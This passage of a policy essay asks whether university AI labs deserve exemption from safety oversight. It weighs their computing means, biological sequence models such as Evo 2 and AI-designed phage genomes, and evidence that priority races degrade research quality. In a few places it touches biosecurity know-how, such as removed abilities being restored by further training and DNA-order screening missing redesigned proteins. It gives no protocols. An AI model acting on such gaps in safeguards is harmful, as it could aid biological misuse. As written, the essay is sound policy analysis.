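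If an open-weight model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe once someone strips its protections, then a university lab has the means to make such a system. A defender of the exemption could argue that the university adds almost nothing, because a company or a hobbyist can alter the same weights, and the company that published them contributed most to whatever happens next. This is a good argument against singling universities out, but it doesn't show that they lack the means. University labs may also be better placed than most to add something new, because they have specialist data and people who understand it, and they tend to publish the result.

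So the premise depends on how dangerous the best open-weight models already are, which companies, rather than universities, decide. A new release in another country could make it false from one month to the next.

### Publishing methods that others use

Academic researchers have always influenced AI more through their ideas than through the size of their models. Klyman and colleagues credit them with nearly all of AI's core technologies, including AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier from the University of Toronto that helped start the current boom. A published method can reduce the computing power everyone else needs.

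Apertus again provides an example. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes three small models, of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, trained by an established technique called distillation. Normally a model learns from the word that comes next in a text. In distillation, a small model instead learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher", here the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, assigns to all the possible next words. This gives it more information per token. If the text continues with "dog", the teacher might also show that "cat" was nearly as likely and "treaty" very unlikely. The developers trained the small models on 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with the teacher's 15 trillion. The project took less than 12 percent of the compute used to train the teacher, and it cost between a half and a tenth as much as comparable ways of training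 small models.

These models are much too small to raise concern, and distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it is better for catching up with existing models than for surpassing them. Other methods reduce the cost of training at larger scales. *Intern-S1* (2025) reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained its first Intern-S1 model through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, at a tenth of the cost of publicly available alternatives.

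If a method cut the computation needed for all of a frontier model's training by a factor of ten, a lab could get the abilities of a 10^26-operation model from 10^25 operations. At the table's rate, Alps would need about four weeks. The law would still treat the result as an ordinary model, because it classifies models by training operations rather than abilities.

The means premise, as worded, remains true when a lab publishes an idea, because the lab has not built a dangerous system. But the premise will become less true as ideas from universities and companies accumulate. Oversight would also be least effective for published ideas, because nobody can tell in advance which of thousands of papers on efficient training will matter to a dangerous project, and a committee that tried to review them all would delay a large part of computer science.

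### Training models on DNA and proteins

A DNA sequence can be written as text using four letters, and a protein using 20, one for each common amino acid. Developers can train a model on these sequences much as they would train a language model on text, by having it either predict the next letter or fill in hidden ones. They don't have to label what each gene or protein does. Evolution has discarded most of the sequences that don't work, so a model can only predict letters well by learning which positions can change, which can't, and which have to change together.

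Biologists use a trained model in two main ways. They compare the probabilities it assigns to a normal sequence and a mutated one, since a mutation with a very low probability is often harmful to the organism. They also use it to generate new sequences, keep those that score well on other tests, and make the most promising ones in a laboratory. Some models work with shape as well as sequence. Biohub's *AI models* page, for example, describes a protein language model trained on billions of sequences and a related model that predicts and designs protein structures.

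The results include proteins that stick to a chosen target, new enzymes, and harmless virus shells that carry gene therapy into particular cells. Other models predict how easily a virus will spread or which drugs it will resist. These models are dual-use. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026) cites a model trained only on sequences from before 2020 that predicted 66 percent of the common mutations that later appeared in the part of the COVID-19 virus that attaches to human cells.

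The largest survey of such models, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, describes a database of 1,196 models released since September 2024. The researchers searched three academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. One language model screened the papers by title and abstract, then by full text, and another extracted details such as each model's size, training data and safeguards. People checked all the details for 72 models that Epoch AI considered notable, as well as every model for which the software had reported a safeguard.

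Epoch AI reports that universities produce the "vast majority" of publicly documented biological models, though it gives no percentage and knows the developer's organization for only about 72 percent of entries. Companies are much more prominent among the 72 notable models, and drug companies may have others that they have never publicly described. Even so, universities dominate the public record in biological AI, whereas companies build most large language models. A rule that exempts universities would therefore leave out a small part of frontier AI but most of the published work in biological AI.

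Only 3.2 percent of the models have a documented safeguard, such as leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data, blocking certain outputs or controlling who may use the model. More than half of those with safeguards are frontier language models, which Epoch AI included because people use them for biology. Safeguards are documented for 95 percent of the frontier language models but only 1.4 percent of the rest, or about 17 models. Only 2.5 percent of all the models have a documented pre-release risk assessment. In an earlier, smaller survey, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards on fewer than 3 percent of about 360 models, so there is no sign that practice has improved much.

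These figures do not mean that 97 percent of the models are dangerous. A model that improves a detergent enzyme may need no safeguard, and nearly half of the database is tools for protein engineering and small molecules, many of them for finding drugs. The survey may also have undercounted safeguards, because the extra check would catch those the software had wrongly flagged but not those it had missed. A better measure would be how many of the models with a dangerous use have developers who took precautions, as a share of all such models, but someone would have to test what each model can do. Aharony argues that hardly anyone has published such tests.

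Computing power is much less of an obstacle here. The training runs for which Epoch AI could find a figure took between 10^17 and 10^24 operations, so the largest was at most about a hundredth of the frontier line. The cluster of 80 A100s could perform 10^22 operations in 12 days. Progress seems to depend more on the quantity and quality of the data, and Aharony notes that in several classes of biological model, larger models do not reliably outperform smaller ones. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) cites a study in which specialized DNA models were better than general-purpose ones at predicting how active genes would be. A small group with good data on one family of viruses might therefore build a better tool for that family than a company with a thousand times as many chips.

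### Evo 2 and the designed viruses

Evo 2, one of the largest biological models, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on the genomes of organisms from all domains of life. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, built it with Nvidia and researchers at several universities, including Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. The model can predict the effects of mutations and write long stretches of new DNA.

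Evo 2's developers worried that a model which could write any genome might help someone design a human virus, so they left viruses that infect eukaryotes (people, other animals, plants and fungi, among others) out of its training data. They kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, which are widely studied and do not infect people. Epoch AI counts Evo 2 among the few biology-specific models whose developers assessed and tested the risks before release.

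In 2025 scientists used models of this kind to design whole phage genomes. According to Aharony, they made 285 of the designs in the laboratory and 16 produced working viruses, several of which were different enough from known phages to plausibly count as new species. A laboratory that can test a few hundred designs needs only one to work, so a success rate of about 6 percent is less of an obstacle for it than for someone with only a computer.

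The experiment showed that a model can write a complete genome for something that reproduces, but it fell well short of showing that anyone could design a pandemic virus. Phages of the type involved have only a few thousand letters of DNA, compared with about 30,000 letters of RNA in the virus that causes COVID-19. Scientists can test a phage quickly and safely by adding it to a dish of bacteria. A virus that spreads between people has to enter human cells, evade the immune system and survive the journey to the next person, and nobody can check most of that in a dish.

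Leaving out data is a sensible precaution, but once the weights are public, the developers can't control further training, which Epoch AI warns can restore some of the missing ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, makes the same point and adds that controls inside a single biological tool are unlikely to be enough on their own. It recommends protections elsewhere, such as having companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests. Screening can miss proteins that AI has redesigned so that they no longer resemble the dangerous original, although upgraded software catches some of them.

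Arc is not an accredited university, so New York's exemption would not cover it. The law would not apply to Evo 2 anyway, because the model falls far below 10^26 operations. The same is true of every biology-specific model for which Epoch AI has a compute estimate, so repealing the university exemption would bring none of them under oversight.

### How much laboratory skill still matters

Before a virus designed on a computer can hurt anyone, someone has to obtain the DNA, assemble it, get it to produce a virus, grow the virus and work out why the first attempts failed. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working beside someone who already has it. Aharony, who wants more research on biological models, concedes that the models may add little to the risk of a catastrophe if these steps remain difficult.

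Skeptics also fairly object that the evidence of risk is weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed studies of language models and biological tools and found that this research was at an early stage, often speculative, and sometimes unclear about its methods. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that companies' tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. It attributes this largely to the limits of what the tests can show, and still considers the danger plausible enough to have justified Anthropic's stricter precautions. It suggests that settling the question will probably require studies of people doing physical laboratory work.

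*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Access to language models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than any written test, because the participants had to handle real equipment and materials. It suggests that, at least in 2025, a chatbot could not replace laboratory training.

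But the trial has little bearing on what a university lab could build. It tested general language models, and the participants didn't use a model trained on DNA or proteins to design anything. The models were also well over a year older than today's, and a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect. Most importantly, the participants were novices, while many people in a university biology department already have the skills they lacked, as well as freezers, incubators and supply accounts. For these people, the difficult part may be the design, which a biological model helps with.

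Using these models also takes less skill than it used to. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents, which are language models that can operate software by themselves. The agents could choose suitable biological tools and begin to use them, though the researchers called for separate tests of whether agents can design anything dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between giving more people existing abilities and giving experts abilities that nobody had before. Agents mainly do the first, and a new biological model from a university lab could do the second. If the lab publishes the model's weights, an agent can then help a less skilled person run it.

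Almost nobody in a university lab wants to cause an epidemic, so the realistic dangers are that an outsider misuses a published model or that an experiment with a designed organism goes wrong. Outsiders' lack of laboratory skill protects against misuse, though less than it used to. It doesn't protect against accidents, because the people running the experiments have that skill.

### Which routes leave the premise standing

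For now, the premise that universities lack the means holds for training a frontier model from scratch. An ordinary university lab would need hundreds or thousands of times more chips than it has, and a national computing center could do it only by devoting most of a machine to the job for months. Exempting universities from rules about such models would therefore weaken oversight very little, but it would also do very little for the universities.

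Because university labs can alter open-weight models, the premise depends on what other people release. It may still be true, since nobody has shown that a stripped-down open-weight model would let someone cause a catastrophe, but university status does nothing to keep it true. Published methods do not directly contradict the premise, but they shorten the time until 10^25 operations or fewer are enough.

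Biological models are the strongest evidence against the premise that university labs cannot build dangerous AI. University labs build most of the published biological models, the computing power is within their reach, and very few of these models come with safeguards. There is still no clear case of a university model that could cause more than 50 deaths, and laboratory work remains a real obstacle for outsiders, so the evidence does not refute the premise outright. But it also does not establish that university labs cannot do serious harm, and the strong version of the exemption argument depends on that claim to exempt all of them from oversight. A defender could argue more narrowly that university labs working on language models cannot yet build anything near the frontier, but would then need another reason to exempt the labs that design viruses.

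## Racing to publish first

Scientists compete for credit, most of which goes to whoever publishes first, so university researchers can have reason to hurry even when they have nothing to sell. This weakens the argument for exempting their labs on the basis of motive, which defenders can make even if they can't show that every lab lacks the means to do harm. The best evidence on how this competition affects research comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Structural biologists who expect rivals work faster and produce worse results, although the evidence concerns the quality of their research rather than its safety.

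### Why the first to publish gets the credit

A company that invents a drug can patent and sell it, but a scientist who works out the shape of a protein usually has nothing to sell, and anyone can use the published result for free. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists keep only one property right in a discovery, "the recognition by others" of their part in it. The economics paper *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) begins with this remark and also cites Partha Dasgupta and Paul David, who wrote in 1994 about credit, rather than direct profit, as a motive for research.

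Under science's priority rule, most of the credit for a discovery goes to the first team to publish it. The rule rewards effort, and it encourages scientists to publish quickly, so that others can build on their work, because they may lose the credit if they wait. But two teams that do the same work equally well get different rewards depending on which finishes first, and this is enough to start a race even without customers or sales. Since academic careers depend on credit, a researcher with no profit motive can still lose a lot by finishing second.

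Scientists' own accounts partly support the motive premise. In a survey for *The culture of scientific research* (2015), they ranked improving their knowledge, making discoveries for the benefit of society and satisfying their curiosity as their three main motives. But around nine in ten considered making discoveries and gaining recognition from their peers to be competitive. Of those who commented on the effects of competition, 29 percent raised problems such as rushing to publish, using less rigorous methods and cutting corners. That figure doesn't measure how often scientists do these things, but it suggests that good motives don't remove the pressure to compete.

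### Choosing when to stop

A companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), models the race as a decision about when to stop working and publish. Two scientists may be pursuing the same project, and neither can see the other's progress. Each first spends time and money trying to get started, for example by growing a usable protein crystal, and may fail. A scientist who succeeds then chooses how long to work, *m*. More time raises the quality of the result, *Q*(*m*), from 0 toward 1, but each extra month adds less than the one before.

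The project's potential, *P*, is what it would be worth if someone did it perfectly. The scientist who finishes first receives

*θ*₁ × e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*),

and the one who finishes second receives

*θ*₂ × e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*).

Here *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the shares of the project's value that each scientist receives as credit, and *θ*₁ is at least as large as *θ*₂. The term e^(−*rm*) reduces the value of credit that arrives later, at a yearly rate *r*. If *π* is the chance of finishing first, a scientist who has started the project can expect

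e^(−*rm*) × *P* × *Q*(*m*) × [*πθ*₁ + (1 − *π*)*θ*₂].

Waiting raises *Q* but lowers *π*. A scientist with no rival stops when the rate at which quality is improving has fallen to *r*, since from then on the delay costs more than the improvement is worth. In an online appendix, Hill and Stein show that a scientist who may have a rival stops sooner, when

*Q*′(*m*)/*Q*(*m*) = *r* + *g*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) / (*Δ* × [2*θ*₁ − *g*(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂)]).

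The left side is the rate of improvement, *g* is the chance that a rival has also started, and *Δ* is the largest possible gap between their starting dates. The long term on the right is the rate at which waiting reduces expected credit. It grows when a rival is more likely, when the two probably started close together, and when first place earns much more credit than second. If both places earned the same credit, the term would be zero and each scientist would work as if alone. Similarly, teams that do not mind losing take full precautions in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, but the priority rule gives scientists a reason to mind.

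Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose quality after *m* years is 1 − e^(−*m*), *r* is 10 percent, second place earns half as much credit as first, and rivals start within a year of each other. With an 80 percent chance of a rival, the extra term is 0.4/1.6, or 0.25. The scientist then stops while quality is still improving by 35 percent a year, instead of waiting until the rate falls to 10 percent.

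| Chance of a rival | Time spent | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 months | 91 percent |
| 20 percent | 24 months | 87 percent |
| 80 percent | 16 months | 74 percent |

In the model, a project's potential affects when a scientist stops work and publishes only by attracting rivals. Important projects offer more credit, so scientists invest more in starting them and are more likely to face a rival. The model therefore predicts that scientists will do their hastiest work on the questions they consider most important. Someone who cared only about the knowledge, and not about who found it, would want both scientists to take as long as they would without a rival.

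### The evidence from protein structures

Testing this prediction requires a field where the quality of the work can be separated from the importance of the topic. Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where most journals and funders require structural biologists to upload their results. Most of these scientists use X-ray crystallography. They grow a crystal of the protein, pass X-rays through it, and adjust a model of its atoms until the model fits the resulting pattern. A scientist in a hurry can settle for a poor crystal or stop adjusting the model too soon.

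The archive calculates or checks several quality scores for each structure, so researchers cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three: the fineness of detail in the X-ray data, the fit between the model and data held back for checking, and the share of the protein's building blocks that sit at implausible angles. To estimate a project's potential, they predicted its citations from facts scientists would know in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. This measure is rough, since the predictions explained only about 18 percent of the variation in actual citations.

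They counted a project as part of a race if another team had uploaded a near-identical structure before the winner's became public. They measured time from collecting the X-ray data to uploading the structure, which leaves out the months spent growing crystals.

The main comparison covers 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company labs. Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th (roughly 10 percent compared with 6 percent). Scientists finished the high-potential projects more than two months sooner, and the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would take an average structure to about the 24th percentile. Lower quality can matter in practice because drug designers need detailed structures, and about 35 percent of the structures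 from these labs fall short of a common threshold for that detail.

Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arose because careless people are drawn to exciting projects. When they compared projects run by the same lead researcher, the gap was still about three-quarters as large. The same researchers tended to do worse work on their more promising projects, which weakens the motive premise that researchers of a certain kind will be careful.

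The gap could also arise because important proteins are harder to work with. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about 10 percent. But size may not capture everything that makes a protein difficult, so Hill and Stein also looked for scientists who worked on similar proteins without racing.

### Researchers with less reason to race

Structural-genomics groups were publicly funded teams set up to map the whole range of protein shapes so that other scientists could use the results. They published papers on only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for ordinary labs, so they had less reason to worry about publishing first.

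If important proteins were only harder to work on, quality should fall equally steeply with potential in ordinary labs and structural-genomics groups. The two did work of similar quality on the least promising proteins, but as potential rose, quality fell much faster in the ordinary labs. Hill and Stein subtracted the structural-genomics groups' decline from the ordinary labs' decline and attributed the rest to competition. By this estimate, competition lowers the quality of high-potential structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. The raw gap of 0.7 therefore probably overstates the effect of racing. The 0.4 estimate may understate it, because the structural-genomics groups did publish some papers and may have cared a little about being first.

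This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. The structural-genomics groups had larger teams and tended to choose simpler, less studied proteins. The method also assumes that any hidden difficulty affected both kinds of group equally. But a separate test gave a similar result. Human proteins attract more competition than those of other species because of their medical uses. Work on them was about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality, even though they are, if anything, slightly less complex.

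Neither structural-genomics groups nor ordinary university labs make a living by selling protein structures. If the lack of a profit motive were enough to keep scientists careful, university labs would not also need to be out of the race to publish first. The structural-genomics groups' mission seems to have protected their work by rewarding useful coverage more than being first. A university lab could adopt such a mission, but being accredited doesn't mean it has one.

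### Asking scientists what they would do

Hill and Stein then ran a randomized survey. They emailed just over 3,000 structural biologists and received 309 complete responses. The survey asked each respondent to imagine having promising early results. It told some that another team was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and others that almost certainly nobody was. Because respondents were assigned to the two groups at random, differences between the groups' answers should reflect the threat of competition.

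Respondents who expected a rival planned to spend 11 months finishing the project, compared with 17 months for those who expected none. Respondents also said which of six checks they would do before submitting a paper: repeating key experiments, running additional ones, reviewing code, reviewing the analysis, proofreading and reviewing the literature. Hill and Stein gave one point for each yes and half a point for each maybe. The average score was 3.4 percent lower among those who expected a rival, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

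The threat of competition cut the planned time by about a third but barely changed the planned checks. Only two of the six checks, additional experiments and proofreading, changed significantly when considered individually. Code review, the check most relevant to AI research, hardly changed. Scientists in a race may work longer hours and drop little of substance, or they may be reluctant to admit, even anonymously, that they would skip something. The protein data support the second explanation, because they record what scientists did and show a considerable loss of quality.

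A larger version of the survey covered structural biology and nine other fields, including cell biology, optics and social psychology. It produced 8,237 usable responses, though fewer than one in ten of the people contacted replied. In every field, scientists who expected a rival planned to finish sooner. Hill and Stein analyzed 11 groups, because they used two overlapping samples of structural biologists. In ten of the groups, scientists who expected a rival also planned fewer checks, and the difference was statistically significant in nine.

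None of these fields was computer science. Hill and Stein expect their results to carry over to fields where scientists agree on which problems matter, finishing second carries a real penalty, and quality comes from steady effort rather than lucky breakthroughs. AI research probably meets the first condition fairly well, because many groups compete on the same public tests. It is less clear whether it meets the other two. Conference deadlines also put time pressure on AI researchers.

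### What losing actually costs

The pressure to be first depends on what scientists think they will lose by coming second. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which the losing team had uploaded its structure to an archive of protein structures before the winner's came out. The losers had essentially finished the work, so the comparison isolates the reward for being first. Losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations, or about 44 percent of the pair's total, and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal.

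Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists about what they would expect in such a race. The table compares the average answers with data from the archive. The last column covers races more like the one in the survey, in which the result was good enough for a leading journal and the losing team was beaten soon after uploading.

| | Scientists' expectation | All projects or races | Most similar races |
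|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27 percent | 3 percent | 8 percent |
| Chance of still publishing | 67 percent | 85 percent | 98 percent |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59 percent | 21 percent | 14 percent |

"They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of Northwestern University's business school. But scientists decide how long to work based on what they believe. In the earlier illustration, with an 80 percent chance of a rival, a scientist who knew the true citation penalty of 21 percent would work for about 22 months and reach 84 percent quality. One who expected a 59 percent penalty would stop after 15 months, at 71 percent quality.

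Better information might therefore slow the race with little downside, but it wouldn't stop it, because even the true penalty for losing is worth avoiding. Doctoral students and small labs have the most to gain from a first big result and the most to lose if someone else publishes before them. Losing a race reduced citations to newcomers' later work by 34 percent, compared with 16 percent for veterans. Prominent labs that beat lesser-known ones received 65 percent of the pair's combined citations, while lesser-known labs that beat prominent ones received only 46 percent.

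The penalty also depends on timing. Papers published within about a month of each other received similar numbers of citations, while those published eight months later received about half as many as the first paper. In a survey by Hill and Stein, 80 percent of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulated a preprint, a public draft of a paper, before journal publication. AI researchers post preprints routinely, so a team that learns of a rival's paper can often release its own within days. That would limit the penalty for coming second and could make AI research less of a race than structural biology, but it could also tempt the team to release work before finishing the last checks.

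### How haste can spread without anyone choosing it

The scientists in Hill and Stein's model calculate what is best for their careers, which a defender of academic researchers might consider unfair. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, simulated a population of scientists who didn't need to make this calculation. The scientists differed in how much data they collected for each study. Larger samples gave more reliable results but took longer, so rivals had more time to publish first. Later generations tended to copy the most successful scientists.

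Over time, the simulated scientists used smaller and smaller samples, and their research became less reliable. Careful researchers lost more races to publish and had fewer imitators, so their methods became rarer. If something similar happens in real science, new researchers may follow their field's normal practice as it gets worse and not think they are cutting corners, so good intentions offer little protection.

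A simulation can show that such a process is possible, but not that it has happened. Tiokhin reported in a blog post, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, that one reviewer considered the main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The basic mechanism does have some experimental support. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) found that players in a laboratory game that imitated research gathered less information when they had to compete.

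Tiokhin and colleagues also used the simulation to test reforms. Scoop protection, in which a journal agrees to publish a result even if another team has just published the same thing, helped. The journals eLife and PLOS Biology already had such policies. Hill and Stein report that eLife's editors knew of researchers who had "rushed a study into publication before doing all the necessary controls". But larger rewards for negative results, or findings of no effect, made research worse. Small studies often miss real effects, so scientists could earn credit by running many of them and reporting that they found nothing.

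Adding a fixed amount of work before each study, such as registering the research plan in advance, also helped. This penalized scientists who ran many quick, weak studies more than those who ran a few good ones. The result complicates the premise that time spent on oversight is a pure loss to research. A short safety screening would also add a fixed amount of work to each project, so it might discourage some of the hastiest ones. But the simulation includes no safety rules, and the benefit would disappear if the screening were slow enough to stop good projects too.

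Structural biologists once limited racing without formal rules. In the field's early days, a scientist who had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually leave that protein alone. This let the scientist work without a rival at the stage where patience improves the result. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce, and structural biologists now keep their projects secret. A defender of the motive premise can fairly cite this custom as evidence that academic communities are capable of restraint, but it failed once competition became intense, which is when it would have been most useful.

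### Quality corners and safety corners

The most serious objection to using this evidence against the exemption is that an inaccurate protein structure is not dangerous. Hill and Stein measured corner-cutting that makes a result less accurate, such as not growing a better crystal. They did not measure corner-cutting that puts other people at risk, such as publishing a biological AI model's weights without testing whether the model can help to design a dangerous virus.

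Scientists who are racing to publish may well guard safety more closely than quality. Someone who skips a final proofread to beat a rival might never skip a test that could save lives. Some safety steps also protect the researchers themselves, and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms have rules about many of these steps. If scientists treat safety as a fixed obligation but will give up some quality to save time, a race could greatly reduce quality while doing very little harm to safety.

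But the incentives for safety are worse than those for quality in one respect. In Hill and Stein's model, scientists delay publishing only because spending longer on the work makes a better paper. A test that protects outsiders usually adds nothing to the paper's value, so a purely self-interested scientist in the model would skip it even with no rival. Real scientists run such tests because they care about other people or because someone requires them.

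Competition increases the credit a scientist gives up by acting on that concern for others. Suppose a scientist in the earlier illustration is considering a three-month safety test that would not improve the paper and that a rival would not run. The delay reduces the scientist's expected credit by 2.5 percent if there is no chance of a rival, and by about 9 percent if there is an 80 percent chance of one. Many people would accept either loss to prevent a disaster. But most safety tests find nothing, and fewer people would accept the larger loss for a test they expect to find nothing.

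In practice, some checks serve both purposes. If a lab writes software to remove data on dangerous viruses from a model's training set, a code review might catch a mistake that let some of it through. The survey is somewhat reassuring, because scientists who expected a rival were about as likely as the others to plan a code review. But the project was imaginary, and no real rival was about to publish.

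A second objection is that the harm from racing was mostly temporary. Other scientists often returned to the same proteins, and their best later versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. It took an average of 3.1 years for someone to improve on a structure. Hill and Stein conclude that the main long-run cost was repeating the work, which they put at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure.

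Scientists can tolerate a good deal of haste because they correct many of their errors after publication. That is a good reason not to worry too much about rushed protein structures, but it doesn't apply to catastrophic risk. Repeating an experiment can't undo an epidemic or the release of a dangerous model's weights.

### Company scientists also race

Hill and Stein's results are evidence of pressure in universities, but they don't show whether university scientists rush more or less than company scientists. The study put both in the same group because both have reasons to publish first.

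People use the motive premise in two ways. If it means that researchers without a profit motive face little pressure of any kind, the evidence counts strongly against it. Many of them are racing to publish first, overestimate the stakes, and do worse work as a result. If it means only that they face less pressure than companies do, it could still be true. A company lab may have to compete for both customers and credit, but it can also profit from a result it keeps secret, while an academic gets almost nothing for a discovery that nobody hears about.

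If university labs are under less pressure than companies, that could justify lighter rules for them but not a full exemption, because they may still be under enough pressure to skip a safety test.

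## Publication pressure and company ties in AI research

AI researchers race to publish, as structural biologists do, but their field also expects them to release code, data and sometimes model weights. Rushing may lead them to skip tests, and releasing their work can make a mistake permanent. If a company learns that its chatbot is helping someone grow a virus, it can block the user, retrain the model or switch it off, but a lab that has published its model's weights can only delete its own copy.

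For catastrophic risk, the pressure to disclose work matters more than the pressure to finish it quickly. A student's hastily trained model is unlikely to hurt anyone while it stays on a university server, unless someone steals a copy or it gets out of control. Even a model tested for a year could do great harm if the tests missed something and anyone can download it. Rushed work makes such a miss more likely, so the risk is greatest when researchers face both pressures.

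### More papers, and too few people to check them

AI researchers present much of their work at annual conferences with fixed deadlines. The table shows how quickly the three main machine-learning conferences have grown. The NeurIPS figures come from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) and *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). The ICML figures come from notices by RIKEN AIP (2025, 2026), a Japanese research center. The ICLR figures come from *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) and the organizers' review of the year (ICLR, 2026).

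| Conference | Submissions in 2025 | Submissions in 2026 | Growth | Acceptance rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 21,575 | 30,709 | 42 percent | 25.7 percent |
| ICML | 12,107 | 23,918 | 98 percent | 26.6 percent |
| ICLR | 11,603 | 19,525 | 68 percent | 27.4 percent |

A paper's chances of acceptance have hardly changed. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 24.5 percent of submissions and ICML accepted 26.9 percent. But researchers write more papers than they used to. *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) reports that authors average more than 4.5 papers a year, over twice the figure a decade earlier. It also says researchers have reason to hurry, because a rejected paper may no longer be new enough for the next conference to accept.

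Publication pressure explains only part of the growth, because AI tools have also made papers much easier to write. ICLR's organizers wrote that competition for jobs pushes even established researchers to use these tools to produce more papers than anyone can review. For 2027 they limited each author to 20 submissions, though they said they found it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to that many.

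The growing number of papers has strained reviewing. ICLR listed 18,325 reviewers in 2025. In 2026, it had two-thirds more papers, and 18,054 people wrote reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that NeurIPS reviewers spent 184,000 hours on the 2026 submissions, assuming two hours per review.

Researchers who fear that a rival will beat them can also post a preprint, which makes their work public before any reviewer has read it. One of the 13 computing researchers interviewed for *Everyone Else Does It* (2025) described using preprints to protect ideas by "putting a time stamp" on them. Gault (2026) reported for 404 Media that submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for AI, physics and mathematics, have doubled in two years. The server received 42,000 papers in October 2026 even though it had started to limit submissions per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions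 to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

### Errors, leakage and failed reproductions

The evidence that deadlines make AI research worse is weak. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) examined 28,086 ICLR submissions and found that last-minute papers scored slightly lower and fared slightly worse. The correlation was about 0.05, so timing explains well under 1 percent of the variation. Disorganized authors might also write weaker papers whatever the deadline.

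Published AI papers seem to contain more errors than they did a few years ago. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 search 2,500 AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, and then check its findings for false alarms. It found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025. The average also rose when GPT-5 read only the first ten pages, so longer appendices do not explain the trend. The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263. GPT-5 caught only 60 percent of the mistakes they planted as a test, so the true totals are probably higher. Most of the mistakes were minor, but about 31 percent of the NeurIPS papers had at least one that might affect how readers interpret the results.

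Bianchi and colleagues suspect haste and overworked reviewers, but they tested neither explanation. Their figures give some reason to doubt that deadlines are the main cause. Papers in TMLR, a journal that takes submissions all year, averaged 5.5 mistakes in 2025, compared with 5.2 at ICLR and 5.9 at NeurIPS. If deadlines caused most mistakes, TMLR papers should have had clearly fewer, although some of them probably began as conference submissions.

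Data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training, can make a model look much better than it is. This happens, for instance, when scans of the same patient appear in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered 20 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found errors in 329 papers. The computer security review found pitfalls in all 30 papers it covered. Kapoor and Narayanan then repeated studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Every paper that claimed a large advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, failed to reproduce because of leakage.

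By May 2024 their online list, also called *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they suggest that this is "a vast underestimate", because systematic searches for leakage often find it in most of the studies sampled. The listed papers mostly come from medicine and other sciences that use machine learning, so they are weak evidence of how common leakage is in AI labs' work. But leakage could make a safety measure look reliable when it is not. For example, if a lab tests a filter for dangerous DNA on sequences that closely resemble its training examples, the filter will score well and may still miss an unfamiliar threat.

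Researchers have also tried to repeat AI results directly. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of highly rated ICML 2026 papers that had code and experiments. After they dropped some they could not test, 36 papers remained. Five people then tried to reproduce each result on separate servers, with help from AI coding agents. The table shows their findings alongside those of three earlier studies that Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) summarize in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*.

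| Material | What the researchers tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 601 computer science papers with code | Running the code | It ran for 48.3 percent |
| 255 papers | Rewriting the algorithms from scratch | 63.4 percent reproduced |
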